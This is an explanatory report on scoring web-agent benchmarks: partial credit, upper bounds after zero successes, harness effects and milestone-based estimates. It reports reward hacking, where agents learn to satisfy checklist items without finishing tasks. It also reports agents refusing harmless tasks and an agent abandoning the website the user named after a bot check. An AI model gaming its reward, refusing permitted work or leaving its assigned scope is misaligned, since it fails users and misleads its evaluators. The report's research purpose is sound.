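Defining and maintaining milestones takes a lot of human work. Annotators defined 2,439 of them for 542 tasks, and the researchers had to repair 18 tasks within three months because websites had changed. They dropped 142 other tasks because the wording was ambiguous or the milestones were hard to define. They also left out every task with a specific date or time, which excludes almost all flight bookings.

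Counting milestones at the end of a run can also hide backward steps. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) recalculates progress P after every step t:

change at step t = P(t) − P(t − 1)

A negative value means the agent has undone earlier progress. If it selects the correct date, March 12, and then changes it to March 13, it loses credit at that step. The record also shows whether the agent in a failed run had met every requirement at some point and then spoiled the result by continuing.

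### The user's constraints

Another approach compares the result with the request, regardless of the steps the agent took. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation* (Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses it for BookingArena, a set of 120 tasks on 20 live booking websites. A language model splits each request into constraints. For example, a request for a hotel in Paris for August 2–3, 2025, has three: the city and the two dates. A model judge then examines the final page and its URL.

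constraint satisfaction rate = constraints satisfied / constraints in the request

A run succeeds only if the agent satisfies 100% of the constraints in the request. Easy tasks average about four constraints and hard ones more than seven. This measure doesn't require anyone to define milestones by hand, but it works only if the request divides cleanly into parts and the final page shows whether the agent satisfied each one.

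| Agent | Booking.com: tasks completed | Booking.com: constraints satisfied | All 20 sites: tasks completed | All 20 sites: constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | 0% | 6.7% | 16.8% | 48.7% |
| Operator | 0% | 55.6% | 33.0% | 68.7% |
| Browser Use | 20.0% | 44.0% | 18.8% | 45.3% |
| UI-TARS | 66.7% | 83.3% | 26.7% | 53.6% |
| The researchers' own agent | 50.0% | 89.2% | 29.9% | 60.2% |

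Claude Computer Use and Operator had equally low success rates on Booking.com, but Operator satisfied more than half of the constraints there and Claude satisfied only 6.7%. Each site has only six tasks, and these versions of the agents date from October 2024 and March 2025, so the numbers are of little use for judging current products. They also don't show why Claude scored so low. For example, it may have been unable to operate the search form, or it may have met a bot check on the first page.

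Scoring each constraint separately gives more information than scoring only whether the task was completed. Operator often chose a date that was one day off, such as May 14 instead of May 15. Such errors help explain why it satisfied 88.1% of the constraints on Google Flights but completed only 40% of the tasks there.

Logeswaran and colleagues' own agent got the location right 79% of the time, the departure date 56% and the number of guests 25%. They suggest that agents do better on constraints they handle early in a task, because later ones depend on earlier steps. That can't be the whole explanation, since booking sites usually ask for the number of guests on the first form.

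The score also depends on the information given to the judge. In one run on the travel site Momondo, a CAPTCHA blocked the agent, but the page's URL still contained the right location, dates and type of rental. A judge that has the URL can give credit for that work. Adding a list of the agent's actions made the judge too generous, because it tended to treat typing "New York" as proof that the words were in the right box. The list raised Claude's measured success rate from 16.8% to 21.8%.

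### Criteria that depend on one another

Counting constraints separately gives an agent credit for adding a bag to the wrong flight. WebArena-Pro avoids this by linking its criteria, so that a criterion fails automatically if one it depends on has failed. Kerboua and colleagues calculate the score for a task with n criteria as:

S = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

Here bᵢ is 1 if criterion i and every criterion it depends on pass, and 0 otherwise. People have to write the criteria and decide which depend on which. The researchers can check some criteria in the site's database and have a model judge others.

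GPT-6.1 Sol, which completed 62.3% of the tasks, had an average partial score of 75.0%. On travel tasks, the figures were 57.7% and 72.4%. These averages include the successful runs, which all score 100%, so they make the failed runs look better than they were. If R is the success rate, the average for failed runs alone is:

(S − R) / (1 − R)

This gives about 34% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 13% for Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model that completed only 5% of the tasks. The true difference is probably larger, because GPT-6.1 Sol completed the easier tasks and its failures were on the harder ones.

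Of the 633 failed runs by the five agents that ran in coding harnesses, 375 received some credit and the rest, about two in five, received none. In one failed run, Kimi 3.1 Pro gathered data from two sites and prepared a sales order, but used up its 50 actions before saving it. An agent that filled in a flight order but never paid would be in a similar position.

Scores also vary with how researchers group the criteria. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a test of collecting and presenting information, groups small checks under larger checkpoints and reports three partial scores. For example, if an agent booking a flight passes all four checks under a search checkpoint and one of two under a payment checkpoint, it has fully completed 50% of the checkpoints. Its average completion per checkpoint is 75%, and it has passed 83% of all checks.

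Separate criteria can make judging more accurate. In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 long tasks on the live web, each with about six criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of the criteria on average and met all of them in 44.5% of the tasks. When a model judge assessed one criterion at a time, its verdict on the whole run matched people's 92.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for a judge that gave a single verdict. The comparison covers only 120 runs by one model, and the people had also marked the runs criterion by criterion, which may have favoured the judge that did the same.

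### Records of what the agent did

Researchers who control a website can have it record each meaningful event, such as adding a ticket to the cart. Emelyanov and colleagues use these records in WebPageBench, so they need no model judge. In their rail purchase task, the software checks for seven events: choosing the departure city, the arrival city, the date, the train and the tariff, adding the ticket to the cart, and paying successfully. The official score is all or nothing, but the researchers keep the result for each event, so they can tell a wrong tariff from a failed payment.

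Event records can miss an error when an agent changes an earlier choice. Quantities have to match the last recorded value, but one matching event anywhere in the run satisfies most other conditions. Under the same rule, an agent asked to book a flight for March 12 would pass the date check even if it selected March 12, then changed the date to March 13 and paid.

Outside researchers can't add event records to an airline's own site, but they can examine the messages the browser sends to it. Zhang and colleagues do this in the second version of ClawBench, which scores the form and the contents of the final request separately.

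The leaderboard's only agent, based on a model listed as Owl Alpha, scored 48.46% and 18.46% on the two measures, or 63 and 24 of the 130 tasks. So it never sent a suitable final request in 67 tasks, and it sent one with the wrong contents in 39. To fix the first group, the agent would need better navigation or fewer obstacles. To fix the second, it would need to check the order more carefully. Many of those 39 requests could have become wrong orders if the software hadn't blocked them.

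The leaderboard ranks agents by the first figure and uses the second only to break ties. An agent that often submits wrong orders could therefore rank above one that submits fewer orders but gets more of them right.

### Finding the right item and acting on it

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* divides a task into two parts. "Exploration" succeeds if the right item is the last one the agent looks at before it first tries to complete the task. "Execution" is the share of these runs in which the agent then completes the task correctly. The overall success rate is roughly the product of the two:

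success ≈ share that found the item × share of those that completed the action

| Agent | Found the right item | Then completed the action | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara | 47.3% | 75.0% | 35.7% |
| GUI-Owl | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.4% |
| UI-TARS | 49.2% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 93.7% | 85.3% |

The three small agents had similar success rates, but UI-TARS was better at finding items and GUI-Owl was better at acting on them. Even so, the first thing to improve in UI-TARS is how it finds items. It would succeed in about three-quarters of the tasks if it always found the right item and its execution stayed the same, but in only about half if it just carried out every action perfectly.

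This method needs a website that tracks which items the agent has looked at, and a task with exactly one right item. The final action is also often small, such as adding a product to the cart or reacting to a message. Claude Sonnet 4.6's result of 93.7% is therefore poor evidence of how well it handles passenger forms and payment pages. The same model passed only a third of the original ClawBench tasks.

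### A failed booking under four methods

Suppose an agent misclicks the calendar and searches for flights to Los Angeles on the wrong day, Saturday, March 13. It chooses the flight with the right number, which is also the cheapest suitable one that day, and picks a fare under $400 that includes a bag. It enters the passenger's details correctly, but the session times out before it pays.

A second agent finds the right flight on Friday, March 12, but gives up when the fare page opens. Neither agent books a flight, so both get an end-to-end score of zero.

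| Method | Wrong date, stopped before payment | Right date, gave up at the fare page |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest of eight stages completed | 6 of 8 (75%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| User's constraints satisfied | 8 of 9 (89%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Criteria with dependencies | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Events recorded | 5 of 7 (71%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

The nine constraints are the two cities, the date, one adult passenger, a nonstop flight, the arrival time, the lowest price, the bag and the $400 limit. The seven events are the same as for the rail purchase, with a flight in place of the train.

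The six linked criteria are the cities, the date, the flight, the bag and total price, the passenger's details, and the payment. The flight depends on the cities and the date, and the bag and total price depend on the flight. The first agent got the date wrong, so it loses credit for the date, the flight, and the bag and total price. It also loses credit for a fourth criterion, the payment, which it did not complete.

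The first agent scores between 33% and 89% depending on the method, and the choice of method also determines which agent scores higher. Even the "deepest stage" method can give the first agent either 75% or zero. It gives zero if the search stage counts only when the date is right and every later stage depends on the search stage.

Either ranking can be defended. The first agent may be closer to completing a booking, because it has shown that it can handle most of the pages and may only need to get better at using calendars. But it was also one click away from buying a useless ticket. The second agent has done nothing harmful, but it hasn't shown that it can handle a fare page, a passenger form or a payment.

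### Objections to partial credit

A partly completed booking is of no use to the traveller. *TREK* (2026), a test of trip planning, shows that an agent can score well on individual criteria and still often fail to produce a usable plan. GPT-5.6's plans contained no invented facts in 94.9% of the tasks and were physically possible in 86.3%, but they met all of the traveller's needs in only 50.7%. Only 46.2% of the plans were right in every respect, and this is the figure that matters most to anyone deciding whether to use an agent.

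A partly correct booking can be worse than no booking. If the agent that got the date wrong had paid, it would have kept its 89% for constraints and gained credit for the payment under the event method. An agent that gave up on the search page would score close to zero but waste only a few minutes of the user's time. Evaluations that report partial scores therefore also need to report a separate count of harmful results, such as wrong purchases.

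The weights are also arbitrary. Counting every constraint equally is itself a choice, and it makes the date no more important than the number of passengers. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) instead gives each part of a task a weight according to its importance and recommends the resulting score for tasks that agents almost never complete:

score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ, where the weights add up to 1

If the date counted for half of the score and the other eight constraints shared the rest equally, the agent with the wrong date would score 50% instead of 89%. *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents* (Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips, 2024) reserves half of the score for the final result and gives one-third of a point for partial success on a criterion. The data could not show that one-third of a point is more correct than half a point.

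Weights matter much less when one agent does better than another on every criterion, because any set of weights then gives the same ranking. When agents have different strengths, the weights can determine the ranking, and so can the choice between partial and full credit. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking tasks, Claude Opus fully passed the most tasks that involved a conversation, but Gemini had the highest average partial score when Opus was the judge, at 0.571 to Opus's 0.566. That gap is far too small to matter, so publishing the result for each criterion would be more useful than a ranking.

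Early stages are usually easier, so an agent can earn a fairly high score for partial progress without reaching the harder ones. The solution is to report each stage's completion rate among only the runs that reached it. Suppose 80 of 100 runs choose the right flight, 40 of those 80 complete the passenger form, and 4 of those 40 pay. The completion rates are 50% for the form and 10% for payment, which makes the problem with payment obvious. An average over all stages would partly hide it.

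The most serious objection to partial scores is that developers can use them as training rewards, and an agent may then learn to collect points without completing tasks. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the broader problem of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in ways its designers didn't intend. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, warn that their own checklists would make an attractive training reward, and that an agent could learn to satisfy the wording of each item. For example, if payment were worth only one point in nine, a booking agent might learn to fill in every form and never pay.

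Some training methods reduce the problem. *SWE-MILE* (2026), which trains agents to write software, bases part of the reward on the change in progress from one step to the next. It also gives delayed credit to earlier actions that led to a milestone, and penalises badly formatted commands. With the progress reward, an agent that repeatedly removed and re-added the checked bag would lose as much as it gained each time. This prevents reward hacking that relies on repetition, but the paper's conclusion that it prevents reward hacking is too broad, because an agent could still learn to satisfy a badly written criterion.

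*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a milestone reward that, in successful runs, goes only to the steps that reached a milestone. In failed runs, the agent gets continuing credit for the progress it made. With any training method, researchers can protect a test by keeping its criteria out of the training rewards.

### Whether partial credit predicts success

Defenders of partial credit mainly want it for diagnosis and forecasting, so they can accept that it has no value to the traveller. The case for diagnosis is strong because a success rate wouldn't reveal specific problems such as Operator's one-day errors and Owl Alpha's 39 wrong requests.

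Qin and colleagues compared runs of office and software tasks with and without written instructions for the task. Both runs failed in 879 pairs, so the instructions made no difference to the success rate in those pairs. With the instructions, the partial score was more than 0.10 higher in 20.9% of these pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%. The instructions seem to have helped on some tasks and hurt on others, though some of this variation would occur between any two runs of the same task.

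The case for using partial scores to forecast progress rests mostly on argument. Mühlbacher and colleagues point out that a benchmark can be used to forecast only if scores improve fairly smoothly over many model releases, and they use partial credit to make that more likely. But partial scores can rise smoothly for years without showing when agents will complete whole tasks. None of these studies has run the direct test, which would be to record the partial scores of several agents that complete almost nothing, then see whether the successors of the higher-scoring agents complete whole tasks sooner.

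The checklist study provides some indirect evidence. A randomly chosen successful run had a higher partial score than a randomly chosen failed run about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single overall rating from the same judge did somewhat worse, at 62%, although the difference could be due to chance. These runs had already ended, so the result doesn't show that the score can predict what a later model will do.

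Logeswaran and colleagues found that partly successful runs are useful for training. They collected 150,000 runs, of which about 16,000 succeeded and 65,000 made some usable progress. A model trained only on the successes completed 25.0% of BookingArena tasks, and one trained on the useful parts of the 65,000 runs completed 29.9%. A model trained on all runs completed 29.4%. The improvement may therefore have come mainly from more data, since selecting runs by partial credit added half a point, which is less than one task.

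Partial credit may reveal ability that completion rates miss. On Booking.com, Operator completed none of its BookingArena tasks but satisfied 55.6% of the constraints. In the audit by Akkil and colleagues, it completed 35% of the tasks on the same site. Those tasks were different and perhaps easier, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Even a partial score that rises with success can't easily be converted into a success rate. If Operator had satisfied each BookingArena constraint independently 68.7% of the time, it would have completed about 14% of the tasks. It actually completed 33%, because its errors were concentrated in some runs. On Booking.com, the researchers' own agent satisfied more constraints than UI-TARS but completed fewer tasks. Evaluators can also use milestones to estimate the probability of full success, but they have to account for how errors cluster in some runs.

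## Estimating a success rate close to zero

GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each passed none of ClawBench's 13 travel tasks. On the other 140 tasks, GLM-5 passed 37 and Flash Lite passed five, so they probably differ in travel ability too, but that difference can't be measured when both score zero. Giving partial credit for steps of a booking avoids this floor effect. An evaluator can also count only complete bookings and calculate how high the success rate could be, given that every run so far has failed.

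### What a string of failures rules out

Suppose an agent completes a booking with probability p and the runs don't affect one another. The chance that all of n runs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the harder it becomes to believe in an unbroken string of failures, and statisticians usually draw the line where the string would have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

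upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It runs slightly high when n is small.

For GLM-5's 13 travel tasks, the exact upper bound on the success rate is 20.6%. An agent that could book one trip in five might also have failed all 13. An agent with a true success rate of 5% would do so about half the time.

| Runs, all failed | Rates ruled out | Cost at GLM-5's average | Cost at Claude Sonnet 4.6's average |
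|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Above 20.6% | $8 | $98 |
| 29 | Above 9.8% | $19 | $218 |
| 299 | Above 1% | $191 | $2,245 |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% | $1,917 | $22,492 |

The costs are based on the averages per task that Zhang and colleagues report. On a live site, time is a harder limit than cost. GLM-5's median run lasted about 29 minutes, so 2,995 runs in sequence would take about 60 days. If the airline noticed the abandoned bookings coming from one network, it would probably block that network long before the runs finished.

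### Thirteen tasks are not thirteen attempts

The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success. GLM-5 attempted 13 different tasks once each, and its chances on them surely differed. The 20.6% still holds as a limit on its average success rate across those tasks, because 13 failures in a row are less likely with unequal rates than with equal rates that have the same average. For any one task, the formula is nearly useless, because a single failure only rules out success rates above 95%. GLM-5 could have been good at one of the 13 tasks and failed it by chance.

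The limit also doesn't apply to travel tasks in general, because the 13 are not a random sample of them. Repeating one task doesn't fix this, since 299 failed attempts at the Los Angeles booking would be good evidence that an agent rarely completes that booking, but wouldn't show how often it could book a hotel in Tokyo.

Repeated runs may also share a cause of failure. If the airline's site rejects the researchers' network, all 299 runs fail for that one reason and provide little more evidence than a single failure. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that test results are grouped, with repeated attempts within questions and questions within subject areas. Analyses that ignore this grouping can overestimate or underestimate a model's ability.

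There is only weak evidence that GLM-5 was worse at travel than at other tasks. It passed 26% of the other tasks, and at that rate it would have failed all 13 travel tasks about 2% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues' table has 64 combinations of model and category, so about one result this unusual would be expected by chance.

### Five ways to score zero

The bound applies to the tested combination of model, harness, prompt, time limit and website, and any of these can cause a score of zero.

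| Cause | What the record of a run would show | Example in the Los Angeles booking |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | The agent reaches the right page and does the wrong thing | It searches for March 13 |
| Blocked site | A bot check or an "access denied" page | The airline shows no flights |
| Broken harness | Rejected commands, blank pages or no web traffic | The browser never opens the airline's site |
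| Refusal | The agent declines the task or stops to ask permission | It won't enter the card number |
| Weak elicitation | The agent has a poor tool, an unclear prompt or too little time | The time runs out while it compares fares |

Elicitation is the work evaluators do on prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do. It overlaps with the other causes, since a better prompt may prevent a refusal and a better tool may make up for a lack of skill.

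One run can also fail in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which GLM-5 had to apply for a one-bedroom apartment in Toronto on Zillow. The site asked it to press and hold a button to prove it was human. The agent tried several ways to do this, correctly concluded that the check existed to stop software like itself, and moved to another rental site, where it typed a search and went idle. Zillow blocked the application, but the agent also made a mistake by leaving the site the user had named. GLM-5 reached the 30-minute limit in 69 of its 153 runs, so a longer limit might have turned some of its failures into passes.

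Evaluators have tried to separate these causes since the early tests of agents. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) had people supervise 48 runs by agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. When a model refused, the supervisor replaced "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan and let the agent continue. One run needed ten such changes, about 6% of the agent's actions. In the same run, the browsing tool listed parts of the page that were off the screen, so the supervisor scrolled to let the agent type. The agent still failed the task, which made lack of skill a more convincing explanation.

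Overriding refusals makes sense in research on what a model can do, but not in a test of a consumer product, because a traveller whose agent refuses to pay doesn't get a ticket.

### GPT-5.4's early exits

GPT-5.4 passed only 10 of ClawBench's 153 tasks, or 6.5%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, where the model worked from screenshots alone, and 67.3% on a version of WebArena. The records of the ClawBench runs suggest that most of the model's failures had little to do with checkouts, so the lack of purchases in Online-Mind2Web probably doesn't explain most of the gap between those two scores.

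| Median per run | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Browser calls | 4 | 61 |
| Messages sent by the browser to websites | 0 | 710 |
| Duration | 196 seconds | 593 seconds |

GPT-5.4 ended 85 of the runs itself. The zero in the table means that in at least 77 runs, half of GPT-5.4's total, the browser recorded no contact with any website. Sites blocking the agent, or the agent picking the wrong date, therefore can't explain those failures. The remaining explanations are a harness fault, a refusal or weak elicitation.

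It is plausible that GPT-5.4 refused some tasks, because ClawBench's prompt gives the model a person's password and card details and forbids it to ask for confirmation. OpenAI says that developers can adjust when GPT-5.4 asks for confirmation, but Zhang and colleagues made no adjustments for individual models. They mention refusals of harmless tasks as a general problem but don't report how many tasks GPT-5.4 refused.

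A harness fault is also plausible, but it would have to be narrow. The same harness, OpenClaw, worked for Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.4 scored 50.3% with it on WildClawBench, a separate set of 60 agent tasks from the developer group InternLM. Any fault was probably in the connection between GPT-5.4 and ClawBench's browser. The recordings of the runs are public, and reading the last message in each of the 85 early exits would probably show whether the harness was at fault.

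Some failures do look like a lack of skill. On the Doodle scheduling task, GPT-5.4 worked for 47 turns but couldn't select time slots in the calendar. It tried about a dozen pieces of its own code to force the selection, then gave up and offered to use another scheduling site. The early exits also can't explain the whole gap. Excluding the 85 runs that ended early, GPT-5.4 passed at most 10 of the remaining 68, or 15%.

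### The same model in another harness

The quickest way to find out whether the harness is causing the failures is to switch to another. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues listed results for a second harness, Hermes, on their project page.

| Model | Tasks | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original 153 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Original 153 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
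| GPT-5.4 | Original 153 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | Newer 130 | 0% | 34.6% |

GPT-5.4's score nearly quadrupled with the Hermes harness. The other two models tested on the original tasks also improved by more than half, so Hermes seems to suit these tasks better in general. GPT-5.4 still scored below Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, which suggests that the harness wasn't its only problem. The Hermes runs may have taken place later, after the websites had changed, but such changes are unlikely to explain gains this large.

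An upper bound calculated from zero successes applies only to the conditions tested, as GLM-5.1's results show. The model failed all 130 runs in OpenClaw, which gives an upper bound of 2.3%. In Hermes it passed 45 of the 130 tasks (34.6%), 15 times as many as that bound would allow. The 34.6% comes from a lenient marking rule, but a strict one still gives 17.7%. The project page doesn't explain the zero in OpenClaw. A faulty setup seems the most likely cause, because GLM-5.1 never sent even a correctly formed final request there, although its predecessor GLM-5 had passed 24.2% of the original tasks in OpenClaw.

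These results also raise the estimate of what agents can do on live sites. In Hermes, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61.4% of the original tasks, nearly double the best score in OpenClaw. The project page doesn't break the Hermes results down by category, so there is no new figure for travel. The page also lists 48.5% and 18.5% as scores for GLM-5.1, while the leaderboard had listed them under Owl Alpha. The page now lists Owl Alpha's scores as 14.6% and zero.

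Evaluators can always try another prompt, so it is unclear how much elicitation is enough. METR (2024) recommends that they start with some basic work on prompts and tools, then sort the remaining failures by whether further work would easily fix them. A browser that never opens is easy to fix, so runs that fail for this reason shouldn't count as evidence that the agent can't do the task. If an agent repeatedly chooses a fare without a bag despite clear instructions to include one, more elicitation may not fix the problem.

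Evaluators also have to decide when to cut a run off. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes both its measured ability and how difficult a task it can solve. Such a limit can produce results like GLM-5's 69 time-outs.

### Multiplying across milestones

Once the harness works, an evaluator may still see no complete bookings. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind dealt with this problem in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They were testing whether agents could do things like acquire resources for themselves, where even a small chance of success matters. They split each task into milestones and started the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each one, as if it had already done everything before. The estimate for the whole task is then the product of the separate success rates:

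P(whole task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × … × P(milestone k, given k − 1)

Suppose a researcher tests the agent on booking the flight to Los Angeles. The researcher builds a copy of an airline's site and gives the agent 20 attempts from each of four starting points.

| Starting point | Milestone | Successes in 20 attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty search form | Chooses the right flight | 12 | 60% |
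| Right flight chosen | Chooses the right fare, with one bag | 8 | 40% |
| Fare and bag in the order | Completes the passenger form and declines the other extras | 5 | 25% |
| Order ready for payment | Pays the correct total | 1 | 5% |

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003

The estimate is 0.3%, or one booking in 333. At that rate, the researcher would need about 1,000 full runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. The milestone method took 80 short runs and also identified payment as the stage where the agent did worst. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that when every milestone is necessary, the product is at least as stable an estimate as one from the same number of full runs. The 0.3% figure is still rough, since it would have doubled if the agent had paid correctly twice instead of once.

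The method can give an upper limit on the success rate even when the agent fails every attempt at every milestone. On one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, each of two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of the four milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed this record. Forty failures of the whole task would have ruled out success rates above 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence. With ten failures at each milestone instead, the hardest case to rule out is a rate of 8.8% at all four, so the limit for the whole task is 8.8% to the fourth power, or about one in 16,600. Phuong and colleagues had reported a limit of one in 2,700, from a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely.

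Such a tiny limit depends on the strong assumption that the success rate at each milestone stays below its measured limit, whatever happened earlier in the run. Suppose an airline's site works properly for the agent in 8.8% of sessions, chosen at random, and rejects all its actions in the rest. The agent then succeeds 8.8% of the time from each prepared state, and multiplying these rates gives one in 16,600. But if the site works at all in a session, it works for the whole booking, so the true rate is 8.8%, nearly 1,500 times the product. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-milestone version of this case and stress that the tests themselves can't show whether the assumption holds.

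Their main subject is what happens when an agent can keep trying. With a small success rate p at each of k milestones and a large number of attempts B, the chance of eventually finishing is roughly:

- B × pᵏ, if every failure sends the agent back to the start
- (B × p)ᵏ / k!, if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed

An attempt here means one try at one milestone. Based on the forty failures, an agent that always has to start again could make at least 169 attempts before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. One that keeps its progress could make only 10. Saved progress increases the risk in the original setting, where success is dangerous, but it helps a traveller. An airline that keeps a half-finished order after a time-out may help a weak agent more than a somewhat better model would.

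### Counting an expert's help

Multiplying the success rates for each milestone gives an estimate of zero if the agent never gets past one of them. Phuong and colleagues handled this case with a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model proposes N possible next steps, and the researchers rank them by the probability the model assigns to each. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first that would make progress. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received.

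If the expert picks the proposal in position i, the help counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, which multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). The factors for positions one, two and three are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. Over an infinite list, the factors add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities.

Suppose the agent has one important decision at each of the four milestones. The expert accepts its first proposal for the flight and for the fare, the third for the passenger form, and the second for payment:

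1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/288

That is about 8.2 bits of help and an estimated success rate of 0.35%. That rate is close to the 0.3% from the milestones only because the example has so few decisions. A real booking might have 40 steps. If the agent's first proposal was right at every step, the expert would contribute nothing, but the formula would still halve the estimate 40 times, to less than one in a trillion.

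### What happened when researchers tested both methods

Højmark and colleagues compared the two methods' estimates with real success rates on ten tasks, which involved writing code, using a command line, and solving logic and maths problems. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a test of general assistants. The researchers ran GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5 on the easier tasks, 100 times on each full task and 100 times on each milestone.

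Multiplying the milestone success rates worked well when a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right result at every milestone in the right order. The real success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the real rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low. Agents were finding correct answers by skipping or reordering milestones, even though the researchers had chosen tasks with a natural order.

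When booking a flight, an agent might choose the wrong fare, notice at the payment page that the total is too high, and go back to correct it. In the milestone test, that would be a failure at the second milestone, which could make the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high, because an agent that starts from a prepared state has no stray tabs or half-filled forms from its own earlier mistakes.

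Expert best-of-N did worse, with estimates that were too low on every task and bore little relation to the real success rates. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the weighting. To correct for an expert's choices, an estimate should use the ratio of how likely the model was to take a step to how likely the expert's procedure was to select it. That ratio is close to 1 when nearly every proposal is acceptable, but the formula caps it at 1/2.

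The critique of expert best-of-N is convincing because the trillion-to-one result follows from the formula alone. The case against milestones is narrower because it rests on ten tasks and two old models. With 100 full runs per task, it also can't show how the method performs on success rates far below 1%, where evaluators need it most. Milestones are still useful for a booking if the researcher picks ones that every route must pass through, such as a complete passenger form and a final request with the right total.

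Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing from other methods for estimating rare events. One is weighted ensemble sampling, developed in physics, which copies the runs that get furthest and gives each copy a smaller weight in the final estimate. This would work in a sandbox that can save and duplicate a website's state, but not on an airline's own site.

### The dispute over sudden gains

When several models in a row score zero on a test and the next one scores high, the newest model seems to have suddenly acquired an ability. Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, when a widely read paper described "emergent abilities" that larger language models had and smaller ones lacked.

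Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo challenged this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the scoring often creates the jump. If a model must add two long numbers and gets credit only when every digit is right, steady progress on each digit appears as a long stretch of zeros followed by a steep rise. With a score that reflects how many digits are right, the same models improve gradually. Højmark and colleagues apply this argument to agents, and the pⁿ model of the flight booking shows the same pattern.

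Shengding Hu and colleagues took another approach in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023). They kept the all-or-nothing score but sampled a huge number of answers to each problem, until some passed. This let them measure success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect, and they found that small models that seemed stuck at zero were improving steadily with size. They used these measurements to predict a larger model's programming score very accurately before training it. Their results don't fully support the view that jumps are an illusion, though, because on some tasks the improvement accelerated with size more than a standard scaling curve allows.

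A traveller may reasonably say that the strict score is the right one. If agents go from completing 1% of bookings to 67% in a year, what people can use them for changes suddenly, even if the error rate at each step fell smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about prediction, and it implies that someone who had measured the error rate at each step could have seen the change coming.

Even that works only if many small errors cause the failures. When a single obstacle stops almost every run, removing it can make scores jump under any scoring method. Kinniment and colleagues planned for this in 2023. Their agents often failed to create accounts on websites, and learning that one skill could have raised all the scores at once. They therefore gave the agents ready-made accounts for most tasks and tested account creation in only some.

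Results from 2026 suggest that jumps can also come from outside the model. AISI found that the limit on computing power affects how fast the best agents appear to improve. GLM-5.1 scored zero in one harness and 34.6% in another, a difference as large as any jump in the debate. A chart of ClawBench scores over time that didn't identify the harness would appear to show a breakthrough in May 2026, even though the model was the same.

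To tell whether an agent's ability to book flights is growing smoothly or in leaps, researchers would need to test successive models on the same booking, in one good harness, often enough to detect very low success rates. Hu and colleagues could sample so heavily because a computer can check a short program in moments. A booking takes minutes and costs more, but the expense is now manageable. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 55 cents a task on WebArena-Pro's copied websites. At that price, the 2,995 runs needed to rule out a 0.1% success rate would cost about $1,650.

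## From occasional success to dependable service

A success rate of 50% can describe an agent that always fails on the same airlines' sites, or one that fails at random on all of them. Researchers have to run each task several times to tell these agents apart. They then report one or both of two measures. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If p is the agent's chance of completing a given task in one run:

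pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of pᵏ

| Agent | One run | At least one of four (pass@4) | All four (pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always completes half the tasks, never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic: completes every task half the time | 50% | 93.75% | 6.25% |

pass@k is a fair measure when someone can cheaply pick out the run that worked, as programmers do by running tests on code. A traveller could have an agent fill four shopping carts and pay for the best one, but can't buy four tickets and keep only the right one.

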